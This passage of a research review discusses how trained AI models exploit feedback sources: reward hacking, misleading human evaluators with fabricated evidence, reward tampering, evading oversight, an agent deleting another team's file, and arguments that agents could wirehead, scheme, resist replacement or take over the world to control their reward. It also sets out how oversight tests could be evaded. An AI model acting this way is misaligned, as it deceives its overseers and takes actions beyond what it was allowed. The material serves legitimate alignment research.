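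The trained model's wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests. In one example, the evaluator accepted the trained model's program, which passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, but not the original model's program, which passed 58.3%. The trained model also wrote code with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their own tests, which the trained model was good at passing.

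When answering questions about texts, the trained models invented or selectively quoted evidence to support wrong answers. The original models also invented evidence, but theirs was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, so evaluators found it less convincing.

In an additional experiment, the researchers rewarded the models only for correct answers. A program had to pass the full set of tests, an average of 34 per problem. The models became more accurate, and the share of wrong outputs that people approved rose much less than it had with the original rewards. In the programming task, both scorers were scripts, so the difference came from the tests they contained, not from whether a person was scoring. However, the comparison doesn't hold the scores constant, because a program that passed two tests and failed the other 32 would get 1 from the original script and 0 from the new one.

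### Problems with the question-answering results

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that major bugs may explain much of the study's question-answering results. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the training code cut each one off after 482, so for most questions the model didn't have enough of the text to work out the answer. The reward models weren't given the text at all, so they could reward an argument only for how convincing it sounded.

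When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code with the general reward model, the trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. They then switched to a model that could read longer texts, gave it and the reward model the full text, and asked it to reason before answering. This time the model's reward and accuracy rose together. They did not rerun the tests on people or try the task-specific reward model.

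Their experiments only partly support their explanation that the missing text caused the original result. When they removed the text again and kept their other changes, accuracy fell sharply, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. So either the newer model or the instruction to reason first must have made some difference. They didn't test these two changes separately.

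Wen and colleagues replied that developers without much computing power often have to shorten texts. They said they had deliberately withheld the text from the task-specific reward model, because people with limited time can't check a long article either. But their human evaluators did have the text and three minutes to look through it, so the reward model was more limited than the people it stood in for.

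The programming result is more reliable. The code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this and similar issues explained most of the effect.

Whether or not the missing text was a bug, it left the reward model unable to check the facts, like the rater described earlier who sees only a log and can't tell when an agent has hidden an error. Such a reward model gives a language model an incentive to sound convincing, even if developers trained the reward model on honest human judgements.

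### From flattery to tampering

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model that learns to exploit one feedback source would go on to exploit a very different one, progressing from flattery to tampering with its own reward. According to Wen and colleagues, the experiment deliberately used flawed rewards that led the model towards known kinds of misleading behaviour, such as flattery, and gave it a hidden place to reason. Williams and colleagues report that the model did make this progression, but only in very rare cases.

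Even a few cases of flattery leading to reward editing suggest that a model can learn something broader than how to please a particular scorer, because flattery works on the scorer's opinions and reward editing works on a program. However, the researchers designed the sequence of tasks to encourage this, so the results give little indication of how often it would happen in ordinary training.

In later experiments, models generalised much more often. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on examples of reward hacking that did only minor harm. The model's rate of successful hacking on tasks where hacking did serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. Training it only on tasks with no oversight raised its rate of hacking that required evading oversight from 23% to 50%. The tasks were artificial and had similar structures, which probably made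 generalisation easier. The model also learned by imitating examples, so it did not have to fool any feedback source.

Anthropic gave a model hints about manipulating rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model learned to cheat and also began to consider harmful goals and cooperate with imaginary bad actors, although the environments had rewarded only the cheating.

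This kind of generalisation makes it harder to compare human and automated sources. If a model trained on feedback from a script later lies to an engineer, her weaknesses may have played no part in how it learned to manipulate.

### Gibberish that outscores good answers

The two simple tests in the programming experiment shared a weakness with human evaluators. Reward models can also have weaknesses that people don't share. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained language models to produce text that was meaningless to people but that reward models scored higher than good answers.

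A language model normally writes readable text and would rarely produce such gibberish by chance, so the researchers applied a fixed code that replaced each token with another. The language model wrote an ordinary answer, the code scrambled it, and the reward model scored the scrambled text. Reinforcement learning then changed the language model's answers to raise that score. The researchers needed only the reward model's scores, not access to its parameters.

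The experiments used two kinds of code. One replaced each token with the token that has the same number in a different model's vocabulary, and the other randomly shuffled a single vocabulary. The table gives the average scores from two reward models, one based on Llama and the other on Qwen.

| Text | Llama reward model | Qwen reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from GPT-5 | 17.48 | 8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
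| Trained gibberish, different vocabulary | 33.64 | 16.86 |
| Trained gibberish, shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 14.81 |

The low scores for random tokens show that the reward models didn't give text high scores just because it was unfamiliar. Before training, text from the shuffled vocabulary averaged −18.15 on the Llama reward model. Only about 1% of the responses scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt, but by the end of training all 800 did. When a user asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, one response repeated programming terms such as "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule", mixed with scraps of several languages. It scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

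The high scores could depend on small details, such as the length of the sample. With the different-vocabulary code, the gibberish averaged more than 30 at its full 2,048 tokens but only about 7 when cut off after 1,792, so someone who tested only shorter samples would have missed the problem.

The Llama reward model had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. It can therefore do well on ordinary answers and still score other text as no human rater would. This is an extreme case of matching local scores without matching response functions. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would find the gibberish, because the researchers supplied the code and removed the usual penalty for moving away from the original model.

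Two automated stand-ins for human judgement can therefore encourage opposite behaviour. Training on simple tests led a model to write programs that misled people, while training on reward models led others to write text that would fool almost nobody. Someone who knew only that the feedback source was automated could not have predicted either result.

### Gridworlds with a hidden score

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* turns nine small gridworld tasks into text and gives them to language models. Some of the tasks have a *hidden* reward, which measures the intended behaviour, as well as the observed reward.

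Three of the tasks have scorers with different weaknesses:

- **Absent Supervisor:** The program penalises a forbidden shortcut only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden reward also counts against shortcuts taken when the supervisor is away.
- **Boat Race:** The agent earns reward by crossing arrow tiles, and is supposed to do this by completing laps. It can instead step back and forth over one tile.
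- **Tomato Watering:** The agent can use a bucket to make all the tomatoes look watered, which raises its reward without watering any of them.

Using the bucket is input tampering, while stepping back and forth in Boat Race is reward gaming.

The researchers first tested four large models without training them on the tasks. In Absent Supervisor, all four tended to take the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 in observed reward and 13.4 in hidden reward. In Tomato Watering, it averaged 13.3 and 3.4, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct got 5.0 on both.

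They then used reinforcement learning to train smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the tasks. Before training, these models did badly on both observed and hidden reward, with no such gap between the two. Training on the flawed reward produced the gap. After training on Absent Supervisor, the largest model had an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. In Boat Race, the two largest models reached an observed reward of about 22 but a hidden reward close to 0, when completing laps would have earned a hidden reward of about 50.

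The same kind of model therefore learned to take a shortcut when one program scored it and to step back and forth when another did. This fits the idea that a scorer's weakness determines which exploit a model learns. But the tasks also differed, and each allowed only certain exploits.

Some of the untrained models' failures may have come from confusion about the goal. The prompts didn't state it, and when the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0. Confusion can also produce misleadingly good results. In a task that tests whether an agent will avoid being switched off, another Qwen model got a high hidden reward because it mistook the off switch for an object to collect.

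### How often current models cheat

These experiments used small or older models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often newer agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It gives 20 models the same 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which each model cheats. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

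Not all of this cheating involves a feedback source. Faisal explains that it covers tampering with the scorer, but also achieving a goal in a way that undermines it and crossing boundaries the agent should respect. For example, one agent that had to free up space in a shared folder deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was using.

In cybersecurity tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, a model has to find a hidden piece of text while staying within set limits. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026), GPT-5.4 broke the rules in 14.1% of 475 runs and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%. These rates differ from Gray Swan's, but they aren't directly comparable because the tasks and the definition of cheating are different.

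The highest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tracker is almost 80 times the lowest, although the models faced the same scenarios. So how often a model cheats must depend partly on the model, not only on the opportunities in the task. The tracker tests only finished models, so it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the feedback sources used in training.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero's (2026) review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck or can't take an easier path. Developers who fix one weakness therefore need to check how the model behaves afterwards. Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour, and that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

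### Why these results don't isolate the source

The strongest evidence comes from comparisons within a single study. Adding a checker changed how the booking assistant deceived its users, and scoring a coding model on all the tests instead of two made it less misleading. In both cases, the researchers changed which behaviours earned a good score. Neither comparison shows what would have happened if a person and a program had given the same scores.

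Comparing one study with another is even less informative, because so much else changes:

| Experiment | Scorer during training | Model trained | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | Language models playing people | Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 | Kahneman-Tversky optimisation |
| Questions about texts | Reward models | Llama 2 7B | Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) |
| Programming | Two simple tests | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | PPO |
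| Gibberish | Reward models | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B | GRPO |
| Gridworlds | Game programs | Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 14B | GRPO |

If the booking assistant seems more deceptive than the gridworld agents, the reason could be the model, the training method, the task or the scorer. EleutherAI found with GPT-OSS and Qwen 3 that the choice of model alone can matter a great deal. None of the five experiments used live human scores during training, so the table contains no direct comparison between a human and an automated source.

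In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) showed agents a teammate's cheat and changed only the label saying whether it had been accepted or rejected. The study involved no training. Nearly every agent copied the cheat when it was labeled accepted, and most copied it when it was labeled rejected. Testing the effect of the feedback source would require keeping the verdict the same and varying who or what gave it.

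### An experiment with matched scores

None of these studies gives two models the same scores from different sources. An experiment could do this using the engineer and the script from the two rooms.

The researchers would start with two copies of one coding model and give them the same bug reports, random seeds and training algorithm. One copy would train on the engineer's scores and the other on the script's. The experiment would have three stages:

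1. **Matching records.** Both sources score every answer, and the researchers discard any answer on which they disagree. The two copies should stay identical. If they don't, something other than the scores has differed, such as the order of the updates.
2. **Separate scores.** The researchers stop discarding answers, and each copy trains on everything its own source scores. The copies can now learn different things from a false claim or an overwritten test.
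3. **Swapped scorers.** The researchers stop training and test each copy with both sources, as well as with a new engineer and a new script.

The first stage would test the claim that only the scores matter when the records match. The second would measure how quickly the copies diverge once the sources can give different scores.

A second pair of copies would test the case where the response functions match. The engineer would score every answer from both copies without knowing which copy wrote it, but one copy would receive her scores through a script that forwards them unchanged. Both copies would face the same response function throughout training as long as neither could interfere with the script. If they ended up further apart than two ordinary runs with the engineer, the researchers would have to look for another difference between the rooms.

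Several controls would be necessary:

- **Inputs:** Each source returns only a number. The copies see no names, error logs or test folders that reveal who or what is scoring.
- **Timing:** The script waits as long as the engineer takes, so that scores enter the same batches.
- **Access:** Both copies have the same permissions and can send the same messages.
- **Isolation:** The copies can't see each other's work. On a new problem with no shared record, Vaid found that 70% of agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

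The exploits should also be equally easy to discover. Suppose the starting model makes a false claim in 1% of its answers and the engineer believes 60% of those claims. This exploit then succeeds in 0.6% of answers. If the model overwrites a test in 0.1% of its answers and the script always accepts this, that exploit succeeds in only 0.1%. Judging by Lyu and colleagues' results, the engineer's copy would probably learn to manipulate first even if nothing else about the engineer mattered. To equalize these rates, the researchers could fine-tune the starting model to overwrite tests six times as often before copying it.

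Swapping the scorers would help show what each copy had learned. For this stage only, the researchers would let the copies find out who or what was scoring them. If the engineer's copy kept making false claims when the script was scoring, it would probably have learned a habit. If it began overwriting tests instead, it might have learned to look for whatever weakness a scorer has. The researchers would need to run the same tests on the starting model, which might already have known how to do both.

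The researchers would also need to repeat the whole experiment many times. Testing one pair of trained models on 1,000 tasks would measure those two models precisely, but the difference between them could still be due to chance in training. They should therefore compare the difference between the engineer's and the script's copies with the differences among several copies trained by the same engineer.

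This would take a lot of the engineer's time. A short run of 50 updates, with 16 answers each, would need 800 scores. At three minutes per answer, that is 40 hours, and ten runs would take 400 hours. Wen and colleagues' entire human study took 150 hours. A language model could play the engineer for much less money, but the experiment would then compare two programs.

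## Wireheading: whether trained agents come to want the signal

An experiment with matched scores could show what each copy of an agent had learned to do, but agents with different goals can behave identically. An agent that reliably fixes bugs might want to make the code work, to win the approval of the engineer who scores it, or to get a high number into the training record. Pursuing the number by taking control of whatever produces it is called *wireheading*. The name recalls a 1954 experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner, who found that rats would work for electrical stimulation through electrodes in their brains.

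Here, an agent *wants* something if it reliably chooses actions that bring it about, even when that means giving up other things. The network doesn't have to contain any explicit thought about it.

### Three goals that earn the same scores

Suppose the engineer runs the code in every answer, and the agent can't edit the file that stores her scores. An agent with any of the three goals does best by fixing the bug, so the scores don't push training towards one goal over another.

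The goals lead to different behaviour once the circumstances change. The table assumes that a false claim takes less work than a fix.

| Situation | Wants working code | Wants her approval | Wants a high number |
|---|---|---|---|
| She runs the code | Fixes the bug | Fixes the bug | Fixes the bug |
| She stops running the code | Fixes the bug | Claims to have fixed it | Claims to have fixed it |
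| A script with one test replaces her | Fixes the bug | Does what she would like, if she might see it | Passes the one test |
| The agent can edit the score file, and she would object | Fixes the bug | Fixes the bug and leaves the file alone | Edits the file |
| Nobody keeps score | Fixes the bug | Does what she would like, if she might see it | Unclear |

An agent that wants a high number treats the engineer and the script the same way. It will satisfy whichever one is scoring, deceive it if that is easier, and bypass it if it can edit the file. An agent that wants the engineer's approval has a reason to deceive her, but it gains nothing from deceiving the script, or from making it always return 1, unless she reads the results. So whether the source affects an agent's tendency to manipulate depends partly on which goal the agent has learned.

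Real training rarely rewards these goals exactly equally. Suppose honest work succeeds 70% of the time, and on 2% of tasks the agent can tell that the engineer would believe a false claim. An agent that wants working code earns an average reward of 0.7. One that wants approval or a high number makes the false claim on those tasks and averages 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 1, or 0.706. Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, argues that people reward small manipulations like these throughout training, which favours agents that predict how people will score them over honest agents.

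However, the extra 0.006 doesn't favour wanting the number over wanting her approval, because the false claim gets the agent both. To separate those two goals, training would have to include tasks where the agent can raise the number without winning her approval. An agent that wants working code but habitually lies on certain tasks could also earn 0.706.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) gives a classical argument that a capable agent will take control of its own reward. Their agents resemble AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations and picks the action with the highest expected future reward.

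In their model, everything the agent observes, including its reward, first passes through a *delusion box*. The agent receives o = d(oᵉ), where oᵉ is the world's original output and d is a program that initially changes nothing. The agent can rewrite d so that a reward of 0 from an engineer arrives as a 1.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability P that it has such a box, and that it would average a reward of r̄ in that case by leaving the box alone. Setting the box to output 1 is worth at least P, even if the attempt earns nothing when there is no box. Leaving it alone is worth at most P · r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would earn full reward when there is no box. Using the box is therefore better once

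P > P · r̄ + (1 − P), which simplifies to P > 1/(2 − r̄).

An agent that averages a reward of 0.5 from honest work will use the box by the time it is 67% sure that it has one. If honest work averages 0.9, the agent will do so by the time it is 91% sure. The source affects this threshold only through the average reward from honest work. A strict engineer gives the agent more reason to use the box than a lenient script does, but an equally strict script would give it just as much reason.

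The argument depends on the agent planning to maximise the reward that reaches its inputs. Ring and Orseau also assume that the agent has already explored enough to be as confident as necessary that the box exists. They don't show that training would produce such an agent.

So far, the agent has nothing to lose by using the box. Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simple case, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" program that always takes the same action and gets no reward. The best reward-maximising agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its own code unchanged. It supplies its own reward, so it no longer needs anyone's approval, but an engineer or automatic updater that could replace its code would still matter to it.

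Ring and Orseau find that an agent would also use the box if it wanted to see a particular series of observations or to predict its observations correctly. An agent that wanted to learn about its environment would not use it, because it would learn nothing from observations it had made up.

*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends calculating utility from the agent's model of the world, much as belief-based rewards do. This requires an accurate model, but the paper points out that a bad model causes simpler failures than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

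### An agent that tests where its reward comes from

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, begin with an agent that doesn't yet know what its reward means. They argue that it can never tell "the message from the referent". A high reward might mean that something in the world pleases the designers, or the reward itself might be what pleases them, and no observation can rule out the second possibility.

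Cohen explains the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Suppose a magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen:

- *Distal*: the reward is the number on the box.
- *Proximal*: the reward is the number that the camera sees.

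The agent can test these hypotheses by holding a piece of paper with a number on it in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.6, the paper shows 0.9 and the agent receives a reward of 0.9, the distal hypothesis is wrong. The agent's best plan is then to control the camera's input and prevent anyone from ever interfering. Cohen thinks this could involve taking over the world, since people would otherwise shut the agent down.

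The argument has six premises, and Cohen and his interviewers discuss ways that several of them could fail.

| Premise | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its reward at least as well as a person would. | A narrow task may not require it to work out its goal as it goes. |
| It plans rationally and understands the value of information. | Cohen has designed an agent that doesn't do this. |
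| It doesn't consider the proximal hypothesis far less likely from the start. | An agent that has only ever played chess has little reason to imagine a computer scoring its games. |
| Testing the hypotheses costs little. | The agent cares only about its next few rewards. |
| Some available plan would give it control of its reward. | Its actions may be too limited, as in chess. |
| It can outwit people who try to stop it. | It is no more capable than they are. |

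A calculation shows how the second, third and fourth premises work together. Suppose the agent gives the proximal hypothesis a probability of 1%. Honest work earns 0.6 per step, controlling the camera would earn 1, and a test takes one step, so the agent forgoes 0.6 by testing. With 1,000 steps left, the test has an expected benefit of 0.01 × 0.4 × 999, or about 4, which is much more than 0.6. With five steps left, the expected benefit is only 0.016, so the test isn't worthwhile. If the agent gives the proximal hypothesis a probability of one in a billion, the test isn't worthwhile even with 1,000 steps left.

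Designers could try telling the agent which rewards don't count, for example by covering the camera a few times and pressing a button marked "not a real reward". But a modified proximal hypothesis would still fit this evidence, namely that the reward is the number the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Cohen suggests that enough exceptions might make the hypothesis so complicated that the agent never considers it, though he leaves open whether this would work.

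He also considers a person who types in how satisfied she is. On the distal hypothesis, the reward is her satisfaction, and she might not be satisfied if the agent took over the world. On the proximal hypothesis, the reward is whatever number comes from her keyboard, so the agent has a reason to take the keyboard from her. With a script, the reward might similarly depend on whether the code works or on what the script returns.

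So whether the agent was working for a person or a script may matter before it runs the test, but not after. An agent that believes it is working for the engineer's satisfaction has a reason not to do things she would hate, while one that believes it is working for correct code has that reason only if upsetting her would affect the code.

The argument also requires the agent to observe its reward. A language model usually can't see its score during training, so it couldn't tell directly whether an experiment had changed the score. It may still be able to run the tests itself and infer its score from the results.

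### Turner's reply

*Reward is not the optimization target* rejects the premise that trained agents aim at reward. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. He argues that reinforcement learning doesn't normally produce such agents, because a reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and those computations are usually about something other than reward.

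Turner's main example is going out for pizza with friends. The first bite releases reward in your brain, which strengthens the thoughts that got you there, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". It doesn't automatically create thoughts about reward. If you had also been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", that thought would have been strengthened too, and you would have moved a little closer to wanting reward for its own sake. Turner therefore thinks wireheading is possible, but that anyone who predicts it has to explain how reward-seeking thoughts would arise and come to dominate.

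He compares asking why an agent wouldn't start thinking about reward early in training to asking why an agent that tidies a blue room wouldn't start thinking about blue walls. Both thoughts would accompany the rewarded behaviour, and he sees no reason to single out reward.

Textbook theorems guarantee that certain algorithms converge on the policy with the highest reward. One of these algorithms, value iteration, keeps a table with the estimated value of every situation and repeatedly passes high values back to the situations that lead to them. If a very rewarding drug existed on the other side of the world, its value would eventually spread back to your home, and the algorithm would send you to get it. Turner replies that real agents don't meet the theorems' conditions, because an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. If an agent never tries tampering, training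 doesn't strengthen its tendency to tamper.

Another argument for reward-seeking is that selecting agents for high reward should produce agents that want reward. Turner objects that the same reasoning would predict that people mainly aim to pass on their genes, because evolution selected them for doing so, yet few people have that as their main aim. Suppose an agent gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object. Selecting for high reward then favors agents that seek the goal, or seek red things, as strongly as agents that seek reward.

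Turner adds that an agent with goals other than reward has a reason to avoid wireheading. If it wants to put rubbish in a bin and understands its training, it will realise that pressing its own reward button would train it to press buttons instead. It leaves the button alone because the rubbish would then stay on the floor. An agent might press the button by accident before it understood this, so he recommends keeping the button out of reach until it does.

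An agent with no interest in reward might still interfere with its feedback source. Turner quotes Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, as saying that an AI would probably want control over the button to stop anyone changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. Similarly, an agent that wants working code rather than a high score might try to stop an engineer or an updater from giving it new standards, much as the gridworld agent avoided the user to protect its settings.

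### Learners that plan and learners that generalise

Turner limits his argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions the agent has taken. A model-based learner predicts the result of each plan and chooses the plan with the best predicted result. If it judges results by predicted reward, it can choose to tamper without having done so before. It could read that its scores are in an editable file, predict that changing the file would give it a score of 1, and make the change at the first opportunity. An agent like this meets the main premise of the delusion-box argument.

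Model-free training can also produce an agent that plans in this way. Suppose the left lever pays out 80% of the time and the right lever 20%, and they occasionally swap. A simple network with no history in its input learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it after a swap, until further training changes its parameters. A network whose input includes its recent rewards may learn to switch even with its parameters frozen. If there is a 1% chance that the levers have just swapped, four failures in a row on the left lever raise this to about 72%, so the network should try the right one.

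The update rule is the same for both networks, but the second has learned a procedure for finding reward, so one can't infer what a trained agent will pursue from the fact that its training algorithm never plans. This doesn't prove that the second network would take control of the payout mechanism.

Cohen makes a similar reply in the interview. He imagines an agent that gets 50 attempts at each of a long series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it has to work out early in each game what raises the score, so it has to treat the score as evidence about its goal. He asks whether an agent could get much more reward than any person "without trying". He accepts that an agent trained only on chess might simply want to win. In his terms, that agent is certain that its reward comes from winning.

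The video games are strong evidence that some agents must pay attention to their scores. They are weaker evidence that an agent would want a high score when it could finish the task without one, because in most games playing well and scoring well are the same thing. A coding agent that always gets clear instructions may also have less need to infer its goal from its rewards.

Pretraining also weakens Turner's original argument. He imagined an agent that learned about reward only after it had acquired other goals. Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has read about reward, graders and AIs that cheat, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner noted in 2022 that he hadn't analysed this case. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did then, partly because models may have picked up the stereotype that clever AIs always seek reward.

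His point about exploration is also weaker for current coding agents such as Mythos 5.1, which often tried to get answers from outside its task materials. However, looking for answers is different from trying to edit the reward.

### Whether reward hacking is evidence of wanting reward

Turner still holds that language models aren't primarily trying to maximise their reward. He argues that people who cite reward hacking against him are confusing it with reward optimization. A model that writes the expected answers into its code has found an unintended way to produce a high-scoring output. A reward optimizer would care about the score itself, and would prefer to overwrite the reward function or search for whatever input the reward model scores highest.

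The behaviour of the model that learned from examples of cheating in Countdown-Code is harder to classify. Rewriting the checking function is reward tampering, but the model may have been copying a trick from its examples without caring about the reward. Turner sees support for his prediction in the experiment that led a model from flattery towards editing its own reward, because the model could edit its reward function but very rarely did.

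A model's written reasoning is also ambiguous evidence of what it wants. A model that writes "to get a higher reward, I should do X" might value reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. It might also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how AIs talk in its training text. The frequent reasoning about graders that Anthropic found in Mythos 5.1 is therefore good evidence that the model thinks about graders, but weaker evidence about what it wants.

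Reward hacking shows that a model can exploit its feedback source, but not that the model wants the signal. This distinction matters for predicting whether the model would look for a new exploit if a different scorer replaced the current one, though it may seem unimportant to a developer whose tests the model has just overwritten.

### Fitness-seekers

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026), an essay by Alex Mallen, accepts that reward-seeking is plausible but argues that several neighbouring goals are about as likely. A *fitness-seeker* wants whatever leads training and developers to keep its way of behaving, or something closely connected to that. The essay concentrates on three kinds:

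- A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* wants a high reward for the current episode.
- A *return-on-the-action seeker* wants the current action to be strongly reinforced.
- A *deployment influence-seeker* wants to be the one whose behaviour the developers put to use, even if this means giving up reward.

The *return* of an action is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later ones counting for less:

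Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ is the discount. If the only reward comes at the end of the episode and γ is 1, every action has the same return, which equals the reward for the episode. An agent that wants return and an agent that wants reward then behave identically, so training can't favour either. The two agents may behave differently if developers score actions separately, as in MONA. Something similar can happen by accident when a training algorithm limits how much it can reinforce any one action.

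All three goals are simple and apply to every task. Redwood Research contrasts them with *scheming*, in which an agent seeks high scores only to gain power for some long-term goal. A schemer behaves just as well in training, but it must repeatedly reason that high scores serve its real aim. If that reasoning never changes what the agent does, it may fade during training, leaving an agent that pursues the scores themselves. This is an argument about what networks learn easily, and the essay doesn't test it experimentally.

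The goals carry different risks. A reward-on-the-episode seeker cares only about its reward on the current episode, which is the set of actions that share a reward. If developers separately reward such a model for confessing to shortcuts, the confession counts as a new episode, and the model has no reason to protect its earlier score. For the same reason, it would probably report a misbehaving copy of itself if developers rewarded accurate reports. An influence-seeker might not report the copy, because the developers could respond by withdrawing both of them.

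A return-on-the-action seeker may be less dangerous, since one action is rarely enough to seize control. It could still coordinate across actions, for example if it expected all of them to be rewarded once one gained control of the reward process. Redwood Research is most concerned about influence-seekers and schemers, which have a reason to behave well while developers can replace them and to take control once developers can't.

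### Incentives from other sources

A fitness-seeker may care about a feedback source only if that source affects training. Redwood Research describes an agent that wants the reward actually used to update its parameters. If it found a bug that let it overwrite that reward, it would do so even if the tests failed and the logs showed a low score. If the developers kept the engineer's scores for their records but trained on scores from a script, the agent would no longer have a reason to please her.

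Outsiders could exploit this. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) warns that many fitness-seekers are so cheap to satisfy that other people or AIs could win them over. It adds that they might even respond to "remote incentives" from someone who had never infiltrated the developer's project. Mallen had taken up the question in February in another essay, *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?*

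Suppose an outsider promises to take over the training process later and give the agent a 1 if it plants a security flaw today. The agent thinks the outsider has a 1% chance of succeeding. If the engineer would notice the flaw and give a 0 instead of the usual 0.7, a 1% chance of a 1 is far too small to make up for the loss. If she wouldn't notice, the agent gets 0.7 from her either way, so even a 1% chance of a 1 is enough to change its choice.

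The offer works only if the agent counts the later reward as its own. An agent that cares only about the present episode would ignore the offer unless the outsider could retroactively change that episode's reward. An agent that wants this particular engineer's approval would not value the outsider's 1. Someone worried about distant incentives therefore needs to know whose reward the agent wants and how much it wants reward.

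### Telling the goals apart

The goals lead to the same behavior in training, so researchers have to put the agent in situations where they lead to different behavior. One way is to guarantee the outcome the agent may want, as Ward and colleagues did by placing the coin in front of an agent. Another is to offer the agent control of its own reward. The table shows what agents with different goals should do if they believe what the researchers tell them.

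| Test | Wants working code | Wants her approval | Wants a high number | Wants to stay in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score will be 1 whatever the agent does, and the engineer will read its answer | Fixes the bug | Tries to please her | Has no reason to work | Fixes the bug |
| The engineer will never see the answer, and a script runs one test | Fixes the bug | Has no reason to work | Passes the one test | Does whatever seems most likely to keep it in use |
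| The agent can set its own reward in an isolated container, and the engineer would disapprove | Declines | Declines | Sets the reward to the maximum | Declines |

The last row is what Redwood Research calls an *honest test*. Developers truthfully offer the agent control over its parameters and training process inside a sealed container. A reward-on-the-episode seeker doesn't care what happens after the episode, so it should accept, even though the developers will then probably decide not to deploy it. An influence-seeker should decline, but so should an agent that simply wants to write good code. The test can therefore expose a reward-on-the-episode seeker but miss an influence-seeker, which is more dangerous.

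The agent also has to believe the offer. It might suspect the developers will interrupt it as soon as it changes its reward and then train it not to do so again. Redwood Research suggests developers could build a reputation for honesty or train models to trust such offers, though it isn't confident that either would work. If developers train directly against the behaviour the test reveals, the agent may simply learn to distrust honest tests.

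Developers can also keep a careful scoring method out of training and use it only for evaluation. If the agent does well by the training scores and badly by the careful ones, it has learned to exploit the source. This result doesn't identify the agent's goal, because a schemer might also exploit the source to avoid being replaced during training by something that scores higher.

Turner has set out what would change his mind. When a model clearly has to choose between a higher reward and completing the task, it would have to choose the reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whoever assigns the reward. This behaviour would have to come from ordinary reinforcement learning, not from instructions to maximise reward or demonstrations of doing so.

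He also proposes a stricter version. The result would have to hold for a model that had never read about AI, or researchers would have to show in some other way that the model wasn't just acting out stories about misbehaving AIs. This would help distinguish the effects of the rewards from ideas about reward that the model already had when training began.

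## Same rewards with a different account of who gives them and why

Researchers can test an agent's goals by telling it how they will score its work, but an agent may also learn this during training. One copy of the coding agent might read in every prompt that an engineer will review its code, while the other reads that a script will run one test. The sameness argument would then not apply, because it requires both copies to read the same inputs, so the two could learn different things from identical scores.

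Knowledge from pretraining, such as what engineers tend to dislike, can't make two copies diverge if they start with the same parameters and see no sign of which room they are in. The copies can diverge only if something they read, such as a prompt or a test file, identifies the source, or if developers give them different background knowledge beforehand, and researchers have tried versions of both.

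### How a description changes what an update teaches

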